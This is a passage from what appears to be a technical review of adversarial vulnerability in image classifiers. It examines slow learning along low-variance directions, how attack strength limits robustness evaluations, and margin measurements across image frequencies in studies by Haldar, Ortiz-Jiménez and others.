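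Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested an older explanation, based on several theorems that use a geometric argument like Daniely's to show that nearly every point in a high-dimensional cube has an adversarial example nearby. These theorems assume that each class spreads fairly evenly over the cube. The researchers enclosed each class in a box aligned with its principal components and found that the box's volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of dimensions grew. The theorems don't guarantee nearby adversarial examples for classes this concentrated. The volume estimate is rough because most of the 30,000 or more images per class were altered copies of a few hundred to a few thousand originals. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks cause the trend.

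The results of the 2026 study are relevant to two predictions about adversarial training. Shamir and colleagues expect it to deepen the dimples, so that fooling the network would take larger perturbations but remain possible. Haldar and colleagues argue that it should eliminate attacks in the extra directions, because perturbed examples spread in all input directions and so close the dimension gap. In the study, adversarial training produced the most robust network in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and resolution, but the adversarially trained networks still became easier to fool as resolution increased. For the ResNet-50 trained this way on food, the mean squared change needed to fool it was 5.6 times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64. The study did not measure directions on and off the manifold separately, but a decline of this size is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial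 training removes the effect of extra dimensions.

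## Slow learning along low-variance directions that carry label information

In a later paper on what they call on-manifold inseparability, Haldar and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to missing weight rather than to volatile biases, which are superfluous weights. They argue that a classifier often needs low-variance directions to separate the classes with a good margin, but that gradient descent learns these directions so slowly that training usually stops too early.

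In the example of birds and insects, the beak is a low-variance feature needed to tell the two classes apart, because their wing lengths overlap. The data is inseparable on the manifold, here meaning along its high-variance directions, but separable in the full space. This would also explain why projecting images onto their leading principal components fails to make networks robust, since the projection discards features like the beak.

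### Why the weak direction is slow

As in the four-point example, each gradient step on the squared loss multiplies the remaining error along a component by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the component's eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is also the curvature of the loss along that component, so η has to stay below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue.

Take two components with variances 1 and 0.01. A step size of 1 removes the error along the strong one in a single step. Along the weak one, each step leaves 99 per cent of the error, and cutting it to 1 per cent takes

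ln(100) / −ln(0.99) ≈ 460 steps.

With the best compromise, a step size of about 1.98, training still takes 230 steps. If the variance is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, training with a step size of 1 takes about 46,000 steps.

The curvature of the logistic loss also depends on the spread of the data, because its curvature matrix is the average of xxᵀ·σ(z)σ(−z), where z is the score. The factor σ(z)σ(−z) falls from 0.25 at a score of 0 to 0.007 at a score of 5, so learning slows further once most examples have confident scores.

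Suppose the wing coordinate is spread evenly from −0.24 to 1.84 for birds, with a mean of 0.8, and from −1.84 to 0.24 for insects. The beak coordinate is 0.1 for birds and −0.1 for insects. With equal numbers of each, the wing and beak variances are again 1 and 0.01. The table shows gradient descent on the squared loss, starting from zero weights with a step size of 1.

| Steps | Wing weight | Beak weight | Accuracy | Distance to boundary, shortest-winged bird | Distance to boundary, average bird |
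|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 89% | Misclassified | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 1.7 | 100% | 0.005 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 3.1 | 100% | 0.055 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 0.13 | 8.3 | 100% | 0.096 | 0.11 |
| Limit | 0 | 10 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The beak weight takes about 1,300 steps, not 460, to come within 1 per cent of its final value. Wing length already predicts most of the labels, which leaves less error to drive changes in the beak weight.

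Accuracy reaches 100 per cent after 48 steps, when the shortest-winged birds are almost on the boundary. A perturbation of length 0.05 can still make the classifier mislabel 6 per cent of inputs after 50 steps, but none after 100. Haldar and colleagues call this stage the "illusion of convergence".

The last column is less favourable to their argument, because the average bird gets closer to the boundary as the beak weight grows. Under perturbations of length 0.2, the classifier is wrong on about 21 per cent of inputs after one step and on all of them in the limit. Learning the weak direction therefore helps only against perturbations shorter than half the gap between the classes along that direction.

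That gap can't be large if the network learns the direction slowly because its variance is low. If the class means lie at +m and −m, the variance along the direction is at least m², and the direction can provide a margin of at most m. Slow learning can therefore explain why a classifier fails under tiny perturbations of ambiguous inputs, but it doesn't explain vulnerability to larger perturbations well.

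### The theorems and their threshold

Haldar and colleagues' data model has d high-variance coordinates. In each, a class fills an interval of length l that extends a distance k past the midpoint between the classes, so the standard deviation within a class is σ∥ = l/√12. The low-variance coordinates are spread evenly around the class means with a standard deviation of σ⊥, and there the classes do not overlap. The overlap enters the results through

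ν = (k/l)^d,

the share of a class that lies on the wrong side of the midpoint in every high-variance coordinate. For the birds above it is 0.12.

For logistic regression with a step size of at most a constant times 1/σ∥², they derive these rates:

- The high-variance weights come within δ of their best values after a number of steps proportional to log(1/δ).
- The low-variance weights need (σ∥/σ⊥)² times as many, up to constants.
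- The loss comes within δ of its minimum at the fast rate if δ is above a threshold C, and at the slow rate if δ is below it. C is at least of order ν·log 2.

The threshold is roughly the loss that remains when the classifier uses only the high-variance directions. The best score it can then give an ambiguous input is zero, which results in a loss of log 2. In the example ν·log 2 is 0.08, but with ν = 0.001 it would be 0.0007, so the training loss can be very small even if the network has not learned the weak directions. With no overlap, the threshold is zero and the high-variance directions are enough for a robust classifier.

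The same rates hold for a two-layer linear network, w·(Ax), trained by updating w and A in turn. The proof adds a step that makes the columns of A orthogonal before each update without changing the network's output. The product Aᵀw then moves much like the weights in logistic regression, so we can learn little from the theorem about the effect of depth.

The proofs show only that the number of steps given by the rates is enough, although the theorems present the rates as lower bounds on training time. The rates also depend on σ⊥, the spread within a class, and ignore the gap between classes, so they imply that a feature with no spread within a class would never be learned. The beak coordinate in the example has no such spread, but gradient descent learns it in about 1,300 steps because the gap between classes also contributes variance.

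The same omission affects their account of adversarial training. They argue that adversarial examples speed up learning along weak directions by raising the variance there. But in a linear model, the worst perturbation moves all birds by the same vector. If the birds move 0.05 along the beak direction towards the insects, and the insects move 0.05 towards the birds, the variance along that direction falls from 0.01 to 0.0025. In a nonlinear network, the perturbations differ between inputs, so the argument may work better there.

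### Long training, second-order methods and batch normalization

If slow learning causes the vulnerability, longer training should reduce it, and so should an optimizer that learns equally fast in all directions. Newton's method does this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix. On a squared loss, it reaches the minimum in one step regardless of the input variances. The curvature matrix is too large to compute for most networks, so Haldar and colleagues used KFAC, which approximates it layer by layer with products of smaller matrices.

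They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for 1,000 epochs, ten times each, with Adam alone and with Adam plus KFAC. The training loss was close to zero after about 10 epochs and test accuracy stayed nearly constant, but accuracy under attack kept rising, much faster with KFAC. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range, the KFAC networks reached about 80 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 40 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. They cite 3.5 per cent for an ordinarily trained MNIST network under an attack of the same strength.

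A larger network, trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam for 4,000 epochs, reached about 60 per cent accuracy under attack at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The paper cites earlier results of 0 per cent for ordinary training and 47 per cent for adversarial training. Accuracy under attack did not improve in networks with batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activations to a standard mean and variance. The paper's explanation is that these networks tend to give all training examples the same margin instead of making the smallest margin as large as possible.

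The claim that an ordinary network is more robust than an adversarially trained one needs a strong test, and the attack here was weak. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly moves every pixel a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. Here each step was 2/255, and the attack ran from a single starting point. On CIFAR-10 it took only 4 steps with a limit of 8/255, so a pixel could reach the limit only by moving in the same direction every time. The 2024 paper reports no stronger attack. In the journal version, *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026) maintain that longer training and second-order optimization improve robustness, and call the batch normalization result an auxiliary finding.

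### Robustness that stronger attacks remove

PGD can fail against networks trained for a long time. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced the standard test AutoAttack, explains that when a network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, the gradient of the loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even if the decision boundary is near. Dividing all scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any prediction.

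The effect on PGD is small after training of ordinary length. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports that correcting for it lowered a CIFAR-10 network's measured accuracy under PGD by 0.87 percentage points when the network was trained without regularization, and by 0.19 when it was trained with weight decay. But the effect grows with longer training, because the cross-entropy loss keeps pushing scores apart even after the network classifies every training example correctly.

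*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) reports that robustness rises long after a network has fitted its data, an effect it calls "delayed robustness". In *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026) reproduced this rise and traced it to two side effects of very long training. One is the rounding problem. The other comes from Adam, which divides each update by a running average of the gradient's size. When gradients stay tiny for a long time, the effective step size becomes too large, the loss becomes unstable and many neurons stop responding to any training input.

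They trained a ResNet-18 without batch normalization on CIFAR-10 for a million steps. With the cross-entropy loss, accuracy under PGD jumped late in training, but practically none of it remained under a version of PGD that rescales the scores. On a small MNIST network, the delayed robustness disappeared when they computed in 64-bit instead of 32-bit precision. In a network trained on squared error, it also disappeared when they replaced Adam with AMSGrad, which limits the effective step size.

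Van den Beemt and colleagues did not test the networks of Haldar and colleagues, but the rounding problem could account for all three of the earlier results, because scores grow with training time, grow sooner with a faster optimizer, and grow less with batch normalization. Until someone repeats those experiments with stronger attacks, the results are weak evidence that learning the low-variance directions makes a network robust.

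Some late robustness may be real. On MNIST, van den Beemt and colleagues found that networks whose loss had been unstable kept a little robustness even under the stronger attacks. They suggest that the attacks may still have been too weak, or that the instability leaves a smaller and more robust network. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a late rise in robustness on MNIST, measured using AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 0.03, half that in van den Beemt and colleagues' tests. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues link the rise to a few very large internal activations. In a small vision transformer, setting the four largest to zero reduced the share of predictions that survived an attack from 40 to 22 per cent, while zeroing four random ones barely changed it. This mechanism differs from slow learning,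 and they did not sort input directions by variance.

### Too much weight or too little

In linear regression, low-variance directions make a model sensitive because their weights are too large. Here the trouble is that the weights are too small. Both can happen in the same model. With noisy labels and a start at zero, the weight along component k after training time t is approximately

wₖ = (1 − e^(−λₖt)) · (w\*ₖ + eₖ),

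where w\*ₖ is the true weight and eₖ is the fitted noise, with a standard deviation of s/√(nλₖ). Signal and noise grow at the same rate, so training time determines how much of the final weight is present but not what it consists of. Noise dominates when λₖw\*ₖ² is smaller than s²/n, that is, when the component explains less of the variation in the labels than the noise variance divided by the number of examples.

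The table shows the weight on a component with variance 0.0001, for n = 1,000 and s = 1, plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Training time | If the true weight is 10 | If the true weight is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95 ± 0.30 | 0 ± 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 6.3 ± 2.0 | 0 ± 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 10 ± 3.2 | 0 ± 3.2 |

Stopping early leaves the informative weight far too small. Training longer corrects this but also gives the uninformative component a weight of about 3 that it should not have.

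In classification, how much the weights along low-variance directions grow also depends on whether the classes overlap. If the high-variance directions separate the training data, the gradient of the logistic loss fades before those weights have grown much, with little loss of accuracy. If the classes overlap, the ambiguous examples keep increasing those weights. Mislabelled examples have the same effect, much like the corrupted images in Tanay and Griffin's experiment.

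Speeding up the weak directions therefore helps when they contain signal and the labels are clean. For error on unperturbed inputs, *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (2020) similarly finds that natural gradient descent, which KFAC approximates, has a lower bias than gradient descent when the signal lies on low-variance directions, and a higher one when the signal is spread evenly. Robustness is a stricter requirement. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero already reaches the minimum-norm interpolator, so a second-order method that fits every label cannot end with a smaller weight norm.

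Experiments with other optimizers give mixed evidence. Muon, a recent optimizer for large models, sets all nonzero singular values of each layer's update to 1, so strong directions no longer dominate the update. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks trained on ImageNet with Muon were more robust to corrupted images than those trained with Adam or SGD. It also proves that, for a one-layer model, Muon reaches a larger margin at the same training loss. However, corruptions are a milder test than adversarial perturbations because they are not chosen to fool the network.

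Ma and colleagues found that networks trained with Adam, which enlarges small updates weight by weight instead of along principal components, are less robust than those trained with SGD. They also removed more than half of the frequency components from training images, either those with the highest frequencies or those with the least energy, and accuracy on the original test images hardly fell. The networks evidently did not need those components for classification, so any weight an optimizer adds to them is more likely to fit noise or a redundant feature than to capture missing signal.

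## Measuring the distance to the boundary direction by direction

In a linear model, the weights show how strongly the output responds along each direction. A deep network has no single weight per direction, and its response varies between inputs. Researchers therefore measure how far an input has to move within a chosen set of directions before the prediction changes. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues base their claim of invariance on such measurements.

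### How to estimate the margin in a subspace

For a linear classifier with score w·x, the margin in a subspace S is

|w·x| / ‖P_S w‖,

where P_S w is the part of w that lies in S. With weights (3, 4) and a score of 5, the boundary is 1 away by the shortest route, 1.67 away horizontally and 1.25 away vertically.

The boundaries of deep networks are curved, so this formula holds only approximately and only nearby. The DeepFool algorithm (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies it repeatedly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues restrict the algorithm to a subspace S. For an input the network assigns to class i, the restricted version works as follows.

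1. For every other class j, compute the gap between the scores of i and j, and the gradient of this gap with respect to the input. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies in S.
2. Divide each gap by the length of its projected gradient. If the scores were linear, this would be the distance to the boundary with class j.
3. Move the input within S to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
4. Repeat from the new point until the prediction changes. The length of the total displacement is the estimated margin.

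An attack of fixed size, such as PGD, would be a poor substitute because it only tests whether the boundary lies within a chosen radius. If the margins in two subspaces are 12 and 102, an attack of length 5 fails in both, so it does not distinguish them. Other attacks also look for the shortest perturbation, but they are slower and harder to tune.

DeepFool takes the step that looks best at each iteration, so it may not find the shortest route to the boundary. The shortest perturbation must meet the boundary at a right angle, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) finds that DeepFool's perturbations often do not. The measured margins are therefore upper estimates of the true distances. The largest margins are probably the least reliable, because a nearly flat score makes the first step very long and takes the input far from where the linear approximation holds.

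### One useful direction among a hundred

To test the method on data with a known structure, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues generated 10,000 training points in 100 dimensions. One direction, the feature, determined the label, and the other 99 contained Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. They rotated the data at random so that the feature did not align with any single coordinate axis. A fully connected network with ten hidden layers of 500 neurons reached 100 per cent test accuracy. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression, which is linear.

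| Directions searched | Number of dimensions | Network, median margin | Network, 5th to 95th percentile | Logistic regression, median margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature | 1 | 2.5 | 1.7 to 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Everything perpendicular to the feature | 99 | 12.4 | 4.9 to 32 | 38 |
| Random subspace perpendicular to the feature | 3 | 102 | 31 to 230 | 193 |
| Unrestricted random subspace | 3 | 27.9 | 17 to 81 | 12 |

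The network's boundary is five times closer along the feature than along all the noise directions together. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that the network has learned a boundary only across the feature and is approximately invariant to the other directions.

They also describe the margin of 2.5 as half the feature size ε, but their definition of the data puts the two classes at +ε and −ε with ε = 5, so a boundary halfway between them would be 5 away from each. A margin of 2.5 requires the classes to lie at +2.5 and −2.5, and the logistic regression results suggest that they did. For a linear classifier on this data, the margin along the feature should vary with a standard deviation of 2.49/38.3 = 0.065 if the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The predicted 5th to 95th percentile range is then 2.38 to 2.60, and the reported range is 2.39 to 2.60. The noise therefore had the stated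 size, and only the feature was half as large as the definition implies. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), a thesis that describes the same experiment, repeats this description of the margin unchanged. The comparison between directions is unaffected because the margins were measured.

The network appears more invariant to the noise directions when they are considered one at a time than when they are considered together. If the boundary were flat and the network responded equally to all 99, a joint margin of 12.4 would correspond to a margin of about 12.4 × √99 = 123 along each one. Moving along a single noise direction would then have little effect, but an attack can use all of them at once. The margin of 102 in three noise directions is so large mainly because the subspace has only three dimensions.

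Some response to the noise is unavoidable, because in a finite sample the noise correlates slightly with the labels by chance. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues derive the resulting margin for a linear classifier after one gradient step from zero. With the classes at ±2.5, their formula gives a margin of about 63 in the 99 noise directions. The logistic regression's margin there was 38 and the network's was 12.4, so the network was less invariant to the noise than a linear model trained on the same data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that the network may have built a more complex boundary than the task required.

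### Noise that training has to suppress

Each noise direction in this test has a variance of 1, compared with 6.25 for the feature, and together they account for 94 per cent of the total variance, so they are not low-variance directions. A linear classifier with equal weights on all 100 directions would add noise with a standard deviation of about 10 to a signal of 2.5, and would be right only about 60 per cent of the time. Training therefore strongly penalises any such response to the noise.

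If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, the same classifier would add noise of only 0.1 to the signal and would make almost no errors. Its margin in the 99 noise directions would be 0.25, a tenth of its margin along the feature. With so few errors to correct, training would probably do little to remove those weights. The synthetic test confirms that a deep network learns to ignore strong, useless variation, as the linear model does, but it provides no evidence about faint variation or unused directions.

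### Why random directions hide the effect

In the unrestricted random subspace, the network's margin was 27.9, between the margin along the feature and the margin in three noise directions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, explain what to expect there. If the boundary is not too curved, the margin in a random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space is about

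√(d/m)

times the unrestricted margin. For a linear score, this is the same factor as in the random-gradient baseline for Shamir and colleagues' on-manifold attacks. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues print the factor upside down, which would make the boundary closer in a smaller subspace.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four convolutional networks, using subspaces with as few as a hundredth of the input dimensions. On average, the margins were within 10 per cent of the prediction. For the synthetic data, the rule predicts a margin of about 14 in three random directions. The measured values were 12 and 27.9, but with only three directions, the overlap with the feature varies a lot between draws.

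Because the rule depends only on the unrestricted margin and the number of dimensions, it gives the same result for all random subspaces of equal size. A network that responds to one direction and a network that responds to fifty would produce the same flat curve if their unrestricted margins were equal. Telling them apart requires measuring the margin along directions that roughly match the ones each network uses.

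### Margins across image frequencies

For images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Along a row of N pixels, numbered i = 0 to N − 1, pattern u has the values

cos(πu(2i + 1)/(2N)).

Pattern 0 is constant and gives the average brightness, and higher-numbered patterns alternate faster between light and dark. In two dimensions, each pattern is the product of a horizontal and a vertical wave. The patterns are perpendicular to one another, so the transform describes the same space using a new set of axes.

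A few low-frequency patterns contain most of the variation in most photographs, as *On the exploitation of DCT statistics for cropping detectors* (2024) explains. This is because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. For example, two neighbours with brightness 0.8 and 0.7 have a coefficient of 1.06 for their shared brightness and only 0.07 for their difference. The DCT patterns are close to the principal components of natural images, so high-frequency directions are roughly the low-variance ones.

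Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins in a series of small blocks of frequencies, with horizontal and vertical frequency rising together. They did not require the perturbed images to have valid pixel values, because they wanted to measure distances to the boundary rather than create realistic attacks. On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10, margins varied much less with frequency. The trends on each data set were similar for training and test images and across the architectures they tried. When they used randomly chosen axes instead of the DCT, the differences disappeared, as Fawzi and colleagues' rule predicts.

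The MNIST and ImageNet curves are evidence against the general claim that networks are most sensitive along low-variance directions. The CIFAR-10 curve fits the claim better, but only partly. On CIFAR-10, a step along a faint, high-frequency pattern changes the prediction about as easily as a step of the same length along a strong pattern, even though the training images vary far less along the faint one.

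Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues infer that a network uses label information at the frequencies where its margin is small. Frequencies where the margin is large can also contain label information. A network trained on MNIST digits without their low frequencies still reached 98.7 per cent accuracy, so the high frequencies contain enough information to identify the digits. Networks trained on ordinary digits have large margins at high frequencies because they make little use of this information.

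### Swapping low and high frequencies

The curves could reflect either the data or a built-in preference of convolutional networks for low frequencies. To find out which, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues computed the table of DCT coefficients for each image, reversed it horizontally and vertically so that low frequencies swapped places with high ones, and transformed it back into pixels. The results look like fine-grained noise to a person, but the operation is reversible and preserves every distance between images, so no label information is lost. They then trained new networks on the flipped images.

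| Data and network | Test accuracy, original | Test accuracy, flipped | Margins on original images | Margins after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 99.35% | 99.34% | Grow with frequency | Roughly reversed |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 93.0% | 91.2% | Fairly even | No clear reversal |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 68.1% | Grow with frequency | Roughly reversed |

The reversal on MNIST and ImageNet shows that the pattern comes mostly from the data. If it came from the architecture alone, the margins would still have been small at low frequencies. CIFAR-10 adds little evidence because its curve is nearly flat with or without the reversal.

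The architecture has some effect too. Flipping only reorders perpendicular axes, and a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights has no preferred axes. So if it were trained with SGD, it would on average do equally well on both versions, and its margin curve would be an exact mirror image. The convolutional networks' curves were not exact mirror images, and on CIFAR-10 flipping lowered the accuracy of three architectures by between 1.4 and 2 percentage points each. The larger drop on ImageNet is harder to interpret, since Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues stopped that training run early to save computation and did not tune it. Later experiments measured such architectural preferences directly.

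According to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, the flipping experiment shows that the information in the data causes the margins. But flipping moves the variance along with the label information, so the high frequencies now both vary most and contain the features that the network used before. A network that relied on directions only because they had high variance would show the same reversal. The synthetic test has the same limitation, because its one useful direction also has the highest variance. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also tried removing frequencies from the training images, which changes the available information more directly but removes the variance at those frequencies as well.

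### Sorting directions by variance

Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, measured margins along principal components in convolutional networks trained on CINIC-10, a collection of small photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. They searched for the boundary within groups of ten consecutive components. The average margin fell rapidly after the first few groups. They conclude that nearby boundaries along components 100 to 1,000 are partly responsible for adversarial vulnerability.

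The measured margins rose again beyond about component 1,000, but Mouton and colleagues do not interpret this as invariance. Their version of DeepFool keeps every pixel within its valid range, and it increasingly failed to find the boundary under this constraint. Resetting out-of-range pixels also changes a perturbation's direction, as Paiton and colleagues point out in criticising other studies, so the perturbations may not have stayed strictly within the ten components.

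Margins would fall in the same way for a linear model whose weights grew as the variance decreased, as happens when it fits noise or learns faint but informative features. On MNIST and ImageNet, by contrast, the margins rose. Both the networks and the data differ, so it is unclear which causes the contrast. CIFAR-10, the most similar data set, gave a roughly flat curve.

Mouton and colleagues mainly wanted to predict which of several trained networks would be most accurate on new images. They compared 550 networks in eight groups, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The unrestricted margin's correlation with test accuracy averaged only 0.24. Restricting the search to the three to eight leading components raised the average to 0.66. For one group of CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.80. This supports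 Tanay and Griffin's argument that accuracy depends on where the boundary lies among natural images and is a poor guide to how close the boundary comes in other directions. However, in one of the two CINIC-10 groups, the unrestricted margin was the better predictor.

### Searching for the closest directions

Paiton and colleagues searched for their 50 perpendicular directions one after another rather than choosing them in advance. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they started with the shortest perturbation that changed the prediction. Each search kept pixel values valid during the optimisation, which avoids the problem with resetting them afterwards. Like DeepFool, the method gives upper estimates of the distances.

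For a normally trained network with 95 per cent accuracy, perturbations of length 0.25 reduced accuracy to 2 per cent along the first direction and 10 per cent along the tenth. At length 0.5, perturbations along any one of the first ten directions changed every prediction. An exact search on a linear classifier with ten classes would find at most nine such directions, because the differences between its ten weight vectors span only nine dimensions. Finding 50 for the trained network means that its response varies with position, and Paiton and colleagues measured considerable curvature at the boundary.

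These results are compatible with invariance to most directions. Fifty directions make up less than 2 per cent of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, and the search selects the most sensitive ones it can find. Deciding whether these directions are discriminative, low-variance or both would require comparing them with the principal components and with the label information along each component.

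## Removing or shifting discriminative features

Measuring a network's margins locates its boundaries but doesn't explain why they are there. To look for the cause, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues altered the training data and measured the margins again. In some experiments they deleted a band of image frequencies, and in others they moved the training points a short distance.

### Training without high frequencies

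On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, networks had fairly even margins across the spectrum, which suggests that they use high frequencies as well as low ones. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then kept only the 16 × 16 lowest-frequency DCT coefficients out of the 32 × 32 in each colour channel and set the rest to zero. The resulting low-pass images do not vary along 2,304 of their 3,072 dimensions.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a deep convolutional network, from scratch on these images. It reached 89.67 per cent accuracy on ordinary test images, about three percentage points less than after ordinary training, and its margins at high frequencies became very large. In the block with the highest frequencies, 95 per cent of the test images had a margin above 5.05. That block covers at most 192 of the 2,304 unused dimensions, so the margin over all of them together could be three or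 four times smaller, or smaller still. They did not measure this joint margin.

The table gives test accuracies in per cent for three architectures.

| Network | Ordinary training, ordinary images | Ordinary training, low-pass images | Low-pass training, ordinary images | Low-pass training, low-pass images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.39 | 61.40 | 85.16 | 84.81 |
| ResNet-18 | 90.05 | 46.99 | 85.47 | 84.77 |
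| DenseNet-121 | 93.03 | 27.45 | 89.67 | 88.51 |

After ordinary training, the DenseNet-121 correctly classifies only 27.45 per cent of low-pass filtered images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain that this network has decision boundaries at high frequencies, so removing those frequencies moves many images across a boundary. The drop in accuracy varies a lot between architectures and is largest for the most accurate network.

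The last two columns show that the invariance after low-pass training is incomplete. A fully invariant network would make the same prediction for an image and its low-pass version, so the two accuracies would be equal. For the DenseNet-121 they differ by 1.16 points, so at least 116 of the 10,000 predictions changed. In all three networks, frequencies that were absent from training slightly improved accuracy. Random weights left over from initialization would not be expected to improve accuracy, so training probably shaped at least part of the networks' response to these frequencies.

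A network can also lose high-frequency boundaries it has already learned. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues fine-tuned the ordinarily trained DenseNet-121 on low-pass images for a few epochs with a small learning rate. Its margins at high frequencies became large, and it still classified 90.79 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

In a related experiment, a DenseNet-121 trained on both low-pass images and high-pass images, which contain only the 16 × 16 highest frequencies, reached 86.6 per cent accuracy on the low-pass images and 57.3 per cent on the high-pass ones. After 30 more epochs on low-pass images alone, its high-pass accuracy fell to 10.0 per cent, chance level for ten classes, and its decision boundaries along high-frequency directions disappeared, even though they had done no harm on low-pass images. Another 30 epochs on both sets raised high-pass accuracy to 59.1 per cent and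 largely restored the boundaries.

The effect also occurs at low frequencies. The ResNet-18 trained on MNIST digits without their low frequencies developed larger margins at those frequencies. Its invariance to them is again only approximate. Its accuracy was 88.4 per cent on ordinary digits, about ten points lower than on filtered ones, so restoring the low frequencies changed at least a tenth of its predictions.

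Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) checked this independently in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* by training convolutional networks on low-pass filtered CIFAR-10 images and adding noise at one frequency at a time. The more high frequencies the filtering removed from the training images, the less such noise affected the network. They also report that attacks on a network trained on low-pass images use mostly low frequencies, but they placed a low-pass filter in front of the network during these attacks, which would produce this result by itself.

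Invariance to high frequencies did not make Bernhard and colleagues' networks robust overall. They trained the networks on full images and penalized them for scoring an image and its low-pass version differently. Under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.03 of its range, accuracy was 41 per cent on SVHN house numbers, but the same constraint gave no robustness on CIFAR-10. An adversary can still change the low frequencies, which the classifier relies on.

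### A small shift that changes the whole boundary

Deleting three quarters of the dimensions changes the data drastically, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also built a synthetic data set in which a very small change has a large effect. It contains 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, and either of two directions alone determines the label.

- Along direction u₁, one class lies at +ε and the other at −ε. A single flat boundary separates them, but every point is only ε away from it.
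- Along direction u₂, the classes alternate. One has clusters at −60, −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40, and the other at −50, −30, −10, 10, 30 and 50. Separating them takes eleven parallel boundaries, each 5 away from the nearest clusters.

The other 98 directions contain noise with a standard deviation of 1. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained the same kind of ten-layer fully connected network as in their single-feature test, varying only ε. When ε was below 0.2, the network used the alternating pattern along u₂ and was almost invariant along u₁. It switched abruptly at about 0.5, above which it separated the classes with a flat boundary across u₁ and did not use u₂. Test accuracy was 100 per cent throughout, and the random seed made no difference.

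Between ε = 0 and the switch, each training point moves by only 0.5, while its noise has a typical length of about 10. The network then learns a boundary only 0.5 away from the data instead of one 5 away. The smaller distance may be only 0.25 if the classes were half as far apart as defined, as they seem to have been in the single-feature test. Deep networks therefore do not always learn the boundary with the widest margin in input space.

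Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training tends to place all points of a class in one connected region, where possible one that also contains the straight lines between them. A flat boundary across u₁ achieves this, but when ε is small, the two regions are so close together that training has difficulty finding the boundary. The researchers leave open whether other mechanisms contribute.

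Learning speed is another possible explanation. At the switch, the variance is 0.25 along u₁ and about 1,200 along u₂. For smaller ε, the network may fit the alternating pattern before its weights on u₁ have grown much, after which the gradient of the loss would hardly increase them. Training for much longer with ε just below 0.5 would help test this. Adding weight decay stopped the network from learning at all, so it did not reach the flat boundary, and its final training accuracy was 50 per cent.

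At ε = 0.2, u₁ predicts every label correctly, but the network still does not use it. So even if networks create boundaries only along discriminative directions, they do not necessarily create one along every discriminative direction.

### What adversarial training removes

Adversarial training also moves the training points by small amounts, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain its effect in the same way. They trained networks against perturbations with a Euclidean length of at most 2 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10, and used an existing ImageNet network trained with a limit of 3. Margins grew at all frequencies, but grew most at high ones. On CIFAR-10, however, the perturbations used in training had almost all their energy at low frequencies.

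In their account, the perturbations hide some discriminative features, so the network learns a different solution without high-frequency boundaries. Similarly, a small shift along u₁ makes the network trained on synthetic data stop using u₂. On frequency-flipped CIFAR-10 images, the perturbations shifted to high frequencies and the largest margin gains shifted to low frequencies. Adversarial training was less effective on the flipped images, where the DenseNet-121 reached 42 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 55 per cent on ordinary images.

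*Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (2023) supports the measurements. It reports that adversarial training greatly reduces vulnerability to high-frequency noise but hardly improves robustness to very low frequencies.

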